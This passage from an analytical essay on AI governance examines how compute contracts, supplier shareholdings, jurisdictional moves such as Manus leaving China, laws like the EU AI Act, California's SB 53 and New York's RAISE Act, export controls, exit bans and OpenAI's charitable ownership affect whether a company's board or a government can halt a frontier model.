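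Commercial contracts often require the supplier's consent before a customer can assign them, meaning transfer them to another company. Staff who resign to start a competitor cannot take reserved capacity with them, because the contract belongs to the developer they left. Reserved chips are like the yacht in Hart and Moore's example because the developer can shut departing staff out of them.

### How much compute a departing team needs

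Suppose that training a model takes 10²⁷ operations, or individual calculations. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 40 per cent of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. With 100,000 chips, the training run takes

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. With 10,000 chips it takes almost eight years, and the model would be hopelessly out of date before it was finished. A departing team therefore needs a host with a great deal of spare capacity.

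Such capacity occasionally becomes available quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the deal would give Anthropic access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. At the speed assumed above, those chips could finish the training run in about 130 days.

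Few departing teams could pay for this themselves. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites SpaceX's June prospectus, which put the price of about 325,000 chips across two sites at $1.25 billion a month. At that rate, roughly $3,850 per chip each month, 100,000 chips for 290 days would cost about $3.7 billion. Even Thinking Machines Lab, Murati's start-up, had reportedly raised only $2 billion. A departing team would also need compute for experiments before the main training run.

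Running an existing model takes far less compute than training one. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it generates, so a model with one trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, but even at 10 per cent of their maximum speed, 1,000 chips could produce 50,000 tokens a second, enough to answer about 1,000 people at once faster than they could read. A partner with a copy of the weights could therefore keep an internal product running with a hundredth of the chips it would need to train a successor, though serving millions of customers would take many more.

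### Moving between Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips

Engineers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips each use different tools. To make a model run fast, engineers write kernels, which are small programs that arrange calculations to suit a particular chip's memory. If a developer changes chips, its engineers have to rewrite many kernels, divide the model differently among the machines, and check that small differences in rounding do not disrupt training. The weights are easy to move, so changing chips is usually simpler for a finished model than for a training system.

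Anthropic spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs, and chips from Nvidia and AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software Anthropic built to assign each job to a suitable chip, which the company told investors took "years of significant investment". Anthropic can now move work between suppliers much more easily than a developer that has used only one kind of chip, but a new company would need time and money to build similar software.

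Anthropic's filing calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Fungible means interchangeable, which is fair for answering customers' questions, because each question can go to a different data centre, but less accurate for training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that lost one supplier could probably redirect its customers within days, but might have to postpone a large training run for months.

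These costs also affect where staff can go. In 2023, OpenAI's researchers would have found familiar Nvidia machines at Microsoft, but at Google they would probably have had to adapt their methods to TPUs.

### OpenAI's move away from a single cloud

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years. In January 2025 the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier if Microsoft declined to provide it. OpenAI agreed to use Google's cloud that summer.

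In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services. OpenAI was now free to add suppliers, but leaving Microsoft would cost it much more. By early 2026, Foley reports, OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Microsoft therefore also had a lot to lose if the two companies fell out.

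OpenAI still had to sell some of its products through Azure alone. In February 2026 it announced that Amazon would be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI also planned to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft objected but did not sue. Under the agreement of 27 April, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, but they must launch on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot or will not support them. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft are capped at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire.

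Wes Miller, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks the April agreement should reassure regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. But OpenAI reduced its dependence on Microsoft partly by taking on new obligations to Amazon, which now has its own reasons to care how OpenAI is run.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic revealed much more about its contracts when it prepared to go public. The table shows its four largest agreements with cloud suppliers, using figures from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

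| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After a similar breach, or for any capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
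| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |

Anthropic has also agreed to lease $161.2 billion of equipment from Broadcom, Rijo reports. Anthropic's first filing, in October 2026, left the total for all its commitments blank, and commentators' estimates ranged from about $542 billion to $800 billion. An amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion. Eight days later another amendment raised it to $900.9 billion, with payments stretching to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

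Anthropic may never have to pay the full $895.4 billion. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that $213.8 billion of it covers arrangements that can be cancelled or that will start only if certain conditions are met. For example, Anthropic will not owe $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. These conditions protect Anthropic from paying for data centres that are never built, but they also mean it may not get the compute it expects.

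Flexible compute contracts are expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The company named this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. It hopes to replace short-term compute through a programme called Anthropic Direct, which secures data-centre space early but waits to order chips until the company's needs are clearer. The board can then still change some of its plans, although Anthropic has to pay for the space either way.

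### Do minimum payments press a board to keep selling?

Minimum payments make it more expensive to halt a model. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. Suppose its board halts a model that brings in $10 billion a year and accounts for $5.8 billion of compute. If Anthropic could return the compute and stop paying for it, the halt would cost $4.2 billion, ignoring other expenses. If it has to pay anyway and finds no other use for the compute, the halt costs the full $10 billion.

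In practice, the company would probably find another use for its chips during the halt. It could sell more of its older models or give the chips to researchers, including those who work on safety. The halt would be most expensive if customers left, and most of them could do so easily. Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic warned investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

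Some of the financing Anthropic gets from its suppliers would also be at risk. Google has agreed to provide up to another $20 billion, but it can defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Zinner notes that Anthropic has historically exceeded these targets. If the board halted a major model for a year, Anthropic could lose revenue and be unable to replace it with the money Google had deferred.

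A company with such agreements can still afford a short pause, although *Who Can Say No?*, a 2026 paper by Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, argues that the capital behind them is a bet on speed and will not let companies slow down. Anthropic's board could afford to hold back one model for several months. On 30 September the company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice what its commitments required over the following year, and it has since raised more by selling shares. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans for revenue growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints.

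The argument is more convincing for a pause of several years. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to grow a lot just to pay these bills. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down in developing more capable models unless the rest of the industry does too. The contracts are probably not the only reason, since the company also expects to lose customers to competitors if it falls behind.

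Before signing a compute contract, a board could ask the supplier to postpone minimum payments for up to six months if the company's safety body orders a halt, and to add those months to the end of the contract. The supplier might agree because it would still get its money, though it might charge more for the delay and would want evidence that the halt was really about safety.

Long contracts can also help a board. A supplier that has promised capacity until 2033 cannot easily threaten to withdraw it to influence a decision in 2028. The contracts also give researchers who want to train the largest models a reason to stay, because the company has the chips.

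### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, own shares in it and sell competing AI products. They also sell Claude to their own cloud customers. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A supplier that wanted to influence Anthropic's board could therefore put pressure on the company's sales as well as its compute. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies gain power when others rely on them for scarce inputs such as compute, and that circular relationships may indicate concentrated markets.

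These suppliers have little formal control, because their stock is mostly non-voting. The stock generally becomes voting stock if they sell it to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The agreements also limit Amazon to 12 per cent of the company and Google to 14.99 per cent, but Zinner points out that each investor can waive its own limit.

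Suppliers also gain influence through the financing they provide. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute capacity under their contracts. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent for its equipment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. The notes let Anthropic pay Broadcom later, but they wouldn't help it pay a different supplier.

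Owning shares in Anthropic probably makes a supplier less willing to cut the company off, because doing so would damage the supplier's own investment. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Such gains also give it a reason to oppose a long halt. A supplier with shares is therefore more likely to press for growth than to threaten to destroy the company, as the superstakeholder argument predicts.

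SpaceX is freer to end its contracts with Anthropic than the three large cloud companies are. Anthropic expects all the SpaceX capacity to be available in December 2026 and will then pay about $3.1 billion a month for it, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX can give notice under one of the agreements in January 2027 and withdraw the compute that agreement covers by early April. Cape Fear Advisors points out that nearly all of Anthropic's conditional capacity will arrive after September 2027, so it may not be ready to replace what SpaceX withdraws.

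SpaceX would also lose a great deal by leaving. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company makes more than half of its money from renting compute to those two customers. But in June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could "easily" redeploy Anthropic's capacity to other customers because compute was so scarce. If that is still true in 2027, SpaceX could credibly threaten to leave. If the shortage eases, SpaceX will need Anthropic more, and Anthropic will find it easier to go elsewhere.

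### Can a supplier cut off service on safety grounds?

After the Colossus 1 deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies taking the right steps for humanity, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) called this a kill-switch clause but noted that it was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. SpaceX told the regulator that it did not have to publish the agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether they include the clause.

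Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk is a poor choice of judge because his company develops Grok, a competitor to Claude, and has had serious safety failures. Euronews reported that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days in early 2026.

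SpaceX may not need a safety clause. Once the initial periods end, it can end the contract for any reason on 90 days' notice, including because it objects to something Anthropic has released. A safety clause would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act immediately, since 90 days is too long to wait when a model is already causing serious harm.

Ordinary cloud contracts usually let the supplier suspend a customer that breaks its rules on acceptable use. In January 2021 Amazon suspended the social network Parler with about a day's notice because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. A supplier could probably do the same if a developer knowingly let its model carry out cyberattacks, but it would have a much weaker case if it merely thought the developer had tested a model too little. Anthropic's published contracts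 do not show whether a supplier could suspend it on either ground, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements.

A supplier can see how much compute a developer uses, but usually not what its safety tests have found. The supplier may also present a commercial decision as a safety measure. A fairer clause would let the developer's own safety body, or an independent panel, ask the supplier to stop running a particular model. The supplier would then carry out the decision without having to judge the danger, and the safety body could stop the model even if the developer's managers refused to cooperate.

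If one supplier cut off a developer that uses several, it might achieve little. Anthropic spent years making its work easy to move, which protects it from an unfair supplier but would also help it keep running a model that a supplier considered dangerous. Suppliers could stop such a model more reliably by acting together. However, competitors that agreed to refuse the same customer might break antitrust law, so they would probably want a government order first.

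## Leaving a jurisdiction, and laws that follow the activity

A government can stop a model only if it has some hold over the developer, its suppliers or its customers. A developer that dislikes a country's rules may therefore try to leave. Manus, a start-up that develops AI agents, moved its headquarters and staff out of China in 2025 and sold itself to an American company. China reversed the sale four months later.

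### How Manus left China

Xiao Hong founded Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and its first product was a browser extension that gave users access to several AI models. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an agent that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Videos of the agent spread quickly, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested $75 million the next month, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The US Treasury then investigated the investment, so Manus faced pressure from Washington before Beijing took an interest.

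That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) describes. The move was fairly easy because Manus ran on other companies' language models and had no large training clusters to leave behind. It mainly moved software, know-how and people.

Meta completed its purchase of Manus for about $2 billion on 29 December 2025. It promised that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its services in China. Most of Manus's employees and its parent company were already in Singapore.

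On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). By the end of March the authorities had reportedly barred Xiao and the company's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement gave no reasons (Chan, Leung and Chan, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

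China based the order on its security review of foreign investment. A country normally uses such a review when a foreigner buys a business on its territory, but Butterfly Effect was by then a Singaporean company. China therefore treated Manus as Chinese because its founders had built it in China. 杨 (2026), in *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东*, reports that state television said the ban was aimed at companies that "bathe" before going abroad, meaning that they wash off their Chinese origins to escape supervision.

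### What the order undid

The parties took more than three months to separate. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems. It also told its own employees to move their Manus projects onto Meta's systems and start no new ones, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Manus announced it would delete some users' data from the period since Meta bought it.

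Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, three earlier investors in Manus, arranged to buy Meta's stake for roughly what Meta had paid, according to 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). A person familiar with the purchase told Chinese media that regulators had led it and private investors had provided the money so that Meta could exit. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

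China's order changed who owns Manus and where it will grow, but had much less effect on where its existing staff and code are. In December 2026 Manus still had more than 100 employees in Singapore and was still operating in Japan and San Francisco, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026). But its owners are now mainly Chinese, it is developing a product for the Chinese market, and all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing. It has also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong stock-market listing, though not before 2027 (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026).

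It also could not remove what Meta had learned. Meta's engineers had about five months with Manus's staff and tools before the separation began. Deutscher reports that Meta worked harder on its own agents after the deal collapsed and produced an app called Muse. There is no public evidence that Muse uses Manus's methods, but a regulator would find it very hard to rule that out.

Meta probably obeyed for commercial reasons. Its social networks are blocked in China, but it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based there, nine times the price of Manus. It also got its money back, though it missed the later rise in Manus's value. Manus's annual revenue rose from $100 million at the time of the purchase to between $400 million and $500 million by June, partly with help from Meta's advertising system. In October investors put in more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion,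 implying the business was worth about $3.5 billion before the new money.

Most deals would be harder to undo than Meta's purchase of Manus. If Manus had been losing customers, the earlier investors might not have wanted it back at the price Meta paid, and Meta would have had more reason to resist. Still, a person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao, in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026), that officials had achieved their aim and that the case could guide how they supervise other Chinese multinationals. China has since blocked SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of the Swiss company ABB's robotics business because it included operations in China, even though both companies are foreign. The companies are considering excluding those operations from the deal.

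### Threats to leave California and Europe

Western developers have threatened to leave far more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and it has since expanded in Europe.

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that this made no sense because the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. He objected mainly that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them, so it is unclear whether the warning affected his decision.

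A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied planning to leave, and the dispute ended when it promised the state's Attorney General that it would keep its headquarters there. The possibility of a move may still have helped OpenAI in the negotiations by giving California a reason to settle.

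Elon Musk moved the registration of SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. Tesla's shareholders approved the same move that June. A new registration changes which state's courts hear disputes between directors and shareholders, but not which product laws apply to the company. It also doesn't require staff to move, and Tesla kept thousands of them in California.

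Developers have also kept products out of a market. In 2024, Meta withheld some Llama models that process images from release in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and the licence for those models excluded companies based there. Meta lost little because it gave the models away, and it continued to sell advertising in Europe.

Suppose a developer makes $4 billion a year in profit from European customers, before the $200 million a year it would spend complying with European rules. Leaving would cost it $3.8 billion a year. A threat to leave would be credible only if the rules also reduced its profits in other markets by more than that, by forcing it to change its models everywhere or delay every release. Moving its headquarters while continuing to sell in Europe would save nothing, because the rules apply to sales in Europe wherever the company is based.

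### Europe regulates what is sold there

The EU's AI Act applies to a company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

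These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the main duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

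If a whole research team moves to another company, the old employer keeps its duties. The new employer takes on its own duties when it sells a general-purpose model in Europe. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who obtains a model's weights and modifies them becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. If a developer clearly excludes Europe from its distribution, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the guidelines require the second company to meet the duties for the model itself.

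The Act has a large gap for models that a developer never sells. If a company trained a powerful model outside Europe and used it only for its own research, the Act's duties would probably not apply until the company put the model on the European market.

### California and New York regulate who trains

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run on 100,000 chips, at the speed assumed in the previous section, passes this threshold after about 29 days. The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a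 safety framework. It must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses only internally, which the European rules largely miss.

The statute can apply to developers headquartered outside California, so a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it kept selling in California. But a company with no staff, assets or customers in the state would be very hard to sue.

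New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Both laws could lose force if Congress overrides them or if federal challenges succeed. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

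Neither state requires a team's new employer to take on the old employer's duties. Suppose 200 researchers leave a large developer for a start-up. The start-up trains a model above the threshold, begins selling it in 2027 and first earns more than $500 million in 2028. California would require the start-up to report on the model when releasing it, but not to have a safety framework until January 2029. If the researchers joined Microsoft instead, the stricter rules would apply as soon as Microsoft trained a model above the threshold, because its revenue already exceeds $500 million.

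Weights are also easy to separate from these duties. California's definition covers a company that used the compute itself, so licensing or copying a finished model and adjusting it slightly does not make a company a frontier developer. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a company that acquired full intellectual property rights in a model, with the seller keeping none, would have taken over the developer's duties. This would have covered an outright sale, but not a licence like Microsoft's, because OpenAI kept its own rights. The amendments then moved the Act towards California's definitions. A legislature could close this gap by applying the duties to anyone who runs a covered model on a large scale.

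### Export controls follow the chips

American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. They cover many chips made abroad, because the rules extend to foreign products made with American technology or software. The controls work as well as they do partly because there are few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses to print them.

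A developer that moves its headquarters still needs these chips. It would need a licence to take them to a restricted country, and so would a new owner. But the controls apply to the hardware much more than to its remote use. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, then trained models on Nvidia chips in a data centre there. The chips never entered China, and the engineers could take the results home.

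Export controls barely cover model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. A developer may still need permission to share specific technical information, but export obligations generally don't follow a team that moves to an unrestricted country.

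The controls do apply to some people because of their nationality. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, and many who worked for Chinese chip companies had to quit or change their duties. The rule applies wherever they live, though it restricts their work but not their travel.

Governments can also change export controls quickly. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after years of restrictions on comparable chips. A control that depends on foreign policy may disappear for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

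### What happens to the duties when people or weights move

China's export rules depend on where a technology was developed. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission, and moving code to an overseas office can count as an export. According to Caixin, the lawyer Zhan Kai thought that Manus's methods for planning tasks and using software tools might fall within the catalogue, even though Manus had no foundation model of its own. If so, it may have needed permission when it moved to Singapore, months before Meta bought it.

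| Law | What triggers it | If a team changes employer | If someone else gets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the European market | The new employer has duties when it sells its own model there | The new holder has duties if it modifies the model heavily, or sells a product in Europe based on a model whose developer excluded Europe |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | The new employer has duties if it trains above the threshold | Usually none unless the new holder does that much training itself |
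| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| American export controls | Sending controlled chips or technology to a restricted destination | Few, except for some work by Americans in China | Few, because the rule on weights never took effect |
| China's technology and investment rules | Chinese origin | The state may restrict the people themselves | The transfer may need permission, and the state may reverse a sale |

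China's approach is the hardest to escape by moving, because a company cannot change where its founders built it. It is also the least predictable, since Manus's investors could not have known from any published threshold whether the company would still count as Chinese after it moved. The European and Californian rules are easier to plan for, which helps honest companies comply but also helps others organize their business to avoid the rules.

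### The case for common rules

A law that covers every large developer selling in a market has an advantage over one company's promise because it also slows that company's competitors. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country agreed to one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there that he would prefer a slower pace but that rivals in other countries were building the same technology about as fast. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would be for him and Hassabis to settle, and he was confident they could.

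Suppose two developers would each gain 6 if both slowed down and 4 if neither did. If only one slowed down, it would gain 2 and its rival 8. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and gain 4. A penalty of 3 for continuing would change this. If its rival slowed down, a developer would gain 5 by continuing and 6 by slowing down. If its rival continued, it would gain 1 by continuing and 2 by slowing down. Both would therefore slow down and gain 6 instead of 4.

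These executives have an interest in saying that they cannot slow down alone. It excuses them from costly restraint until everyone else agrees to slow down too, which may never happen. But their argument is sound for anything longer than a short pause, and one test of their sincerity is whether their companies support binding rules when a legislature proposes them.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter a company. California can seek at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and Anthropic earns that much in less than eight minutes. Such a fine may embarrass a company, but it would not change the calculation in the example. A developer that expected to gain a lasting lead might find even the European maximum of about $2 billion worth paying.

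Enforcement is harder still against a company with no assets in the country. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download its open models from other websites. A regulator can make an uncooperative foreign company's model less convenient to use and forbid large local companies to build on it, but it can't do much about individuals who run the weights themselves.

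Compliance costs are a weaker objection for the largest developers, which already do much of the required testing. The same paperwork would be more expensive for smaller companies. California's revenue threshold exempts them from the stricter duties, but it also lets a team that leaves for a start-up avoid those duties. Lowering the revenue threshold would close that gap but make it harder to start a competitor. A better compromise might be to keep the paperwork light for small companies while requiring every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, to test for the most serious dangers.

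Differences between countries' rules cause other problems. Users may wait months for a product, as Europeans did for some of Meta's models, and places with lighter rules can attract developers. Lianhe Zaobao points out that Singapore gained offices from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral during the Manus dispute. Stability and access to Asian customers may matter more to these companies than light regulation, though.

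### Exit bans

A government that can keep researchers from leaving has a much stronger hold on a company than one that can only fine it. China has used this power more widely since it investigated Manus. In 2026 it began requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. In September it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

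New Chinese border rules took effect on 15 September. Citizens who break the rules on technology exports or imports can be banned from leaving the country if the violation endangers industrial or technological security. People who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to the Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

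Supporters can point out that these people carry know-how their country helped create, and that the United States also tries to keep advanced technology from its rival. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted by Chan and colleagues, compared the ban on the Manus deal to American export controls and investment restrictions. The comparison is fair for the ban on the sale but much weaker for restrictions on travel, because American controls mostly limit what people may sell or do for a living.

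International human rights law recognises everyone's right to leave any country, including their own. It allows exceptions for national security, but only if they are necessary and proportionate. A rule that stops a researcher's child from going on holiday is very hard to defend as either. By contrast, a DeepMind researcher under a 12-month noncompete is paid during that time, can ask a judge to review the restriction and can live anywhere.

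Exit bans may also drive away the people they are meant to keep. A founder who expects to lose the freedom to travel once her company succeeds has a reason to emigrate before starting it. Chinese researchers already abroad may decide not to return. Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that the controls have also worried foreign companies and investors.

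China lifted the restrictions on Xiao and Ji once Manus had separated from Meta. According to 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, Xiao was telling employees in August that he would soon return to Singapore. He was there when Manus launched its new version in late September. The two men knew at least as much about Manus's technology then as they had in March, so the restrictions make more sense as a way to pressure the parties to the sale than to protect secrets.

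## Company controls designed to outlast departures

Developers outside China cannot stop their researchers from travelling or resigning, so a board that wants to keep control after a departure has to prepare beforehand. It can give people reasons to stay, or limit the damage if they go. It can also try to make whoever receives the staff, weights or compute follow the old company's rules. Most controls companies have adopted so far strengthen the board's legal powers, which only partly serves these aims.

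### Charitable ownership at OpenAI

In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control of the business. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, describe the other requirements they imposed that October.

The safety committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Most of the Group's directors must be independent of its management. The officials also defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee decides, so managers cannot easily dismiss a halt as a commercial matter. The Group's charter protects directors from liability when they put the mission first on these issues.

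In return, the other shareholders can remove up to a third of the Group's directors in any 12 months, if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree. When the deal closed, these shareholders owned 74 per cent of the Group, including Microsoft's 27 per cent. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft had about 36 per cent of the votes outside the Foundation, so the others could not reach two-thirds without it. Fried and Reiter doubt that the removal power matters much, because the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements.

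The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who act against the mission, or fails to remove them. This makes the controls harder to drop than the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract, which Microsoft and OpenAI ended on their own. But pressure to loosen the controls may grow. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI is moving towards a stock-market listing, and new investors may want it to ask the attorneys general for easier terms.

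These conditions don't apply to a researcher who resigns or to the company that hires her. If OpenAI's staff threatened to leave again, as they did in 2023, the Foundation would keep its shares and the company would keep its weights and contracts. But Fried and Reiter think the Foundation may avoid slowing the company down for fear that engineers would take abandoned projects elsewhere. The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid a confrontation. OpenAI's lawyers valued the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). If a halt reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on charity.

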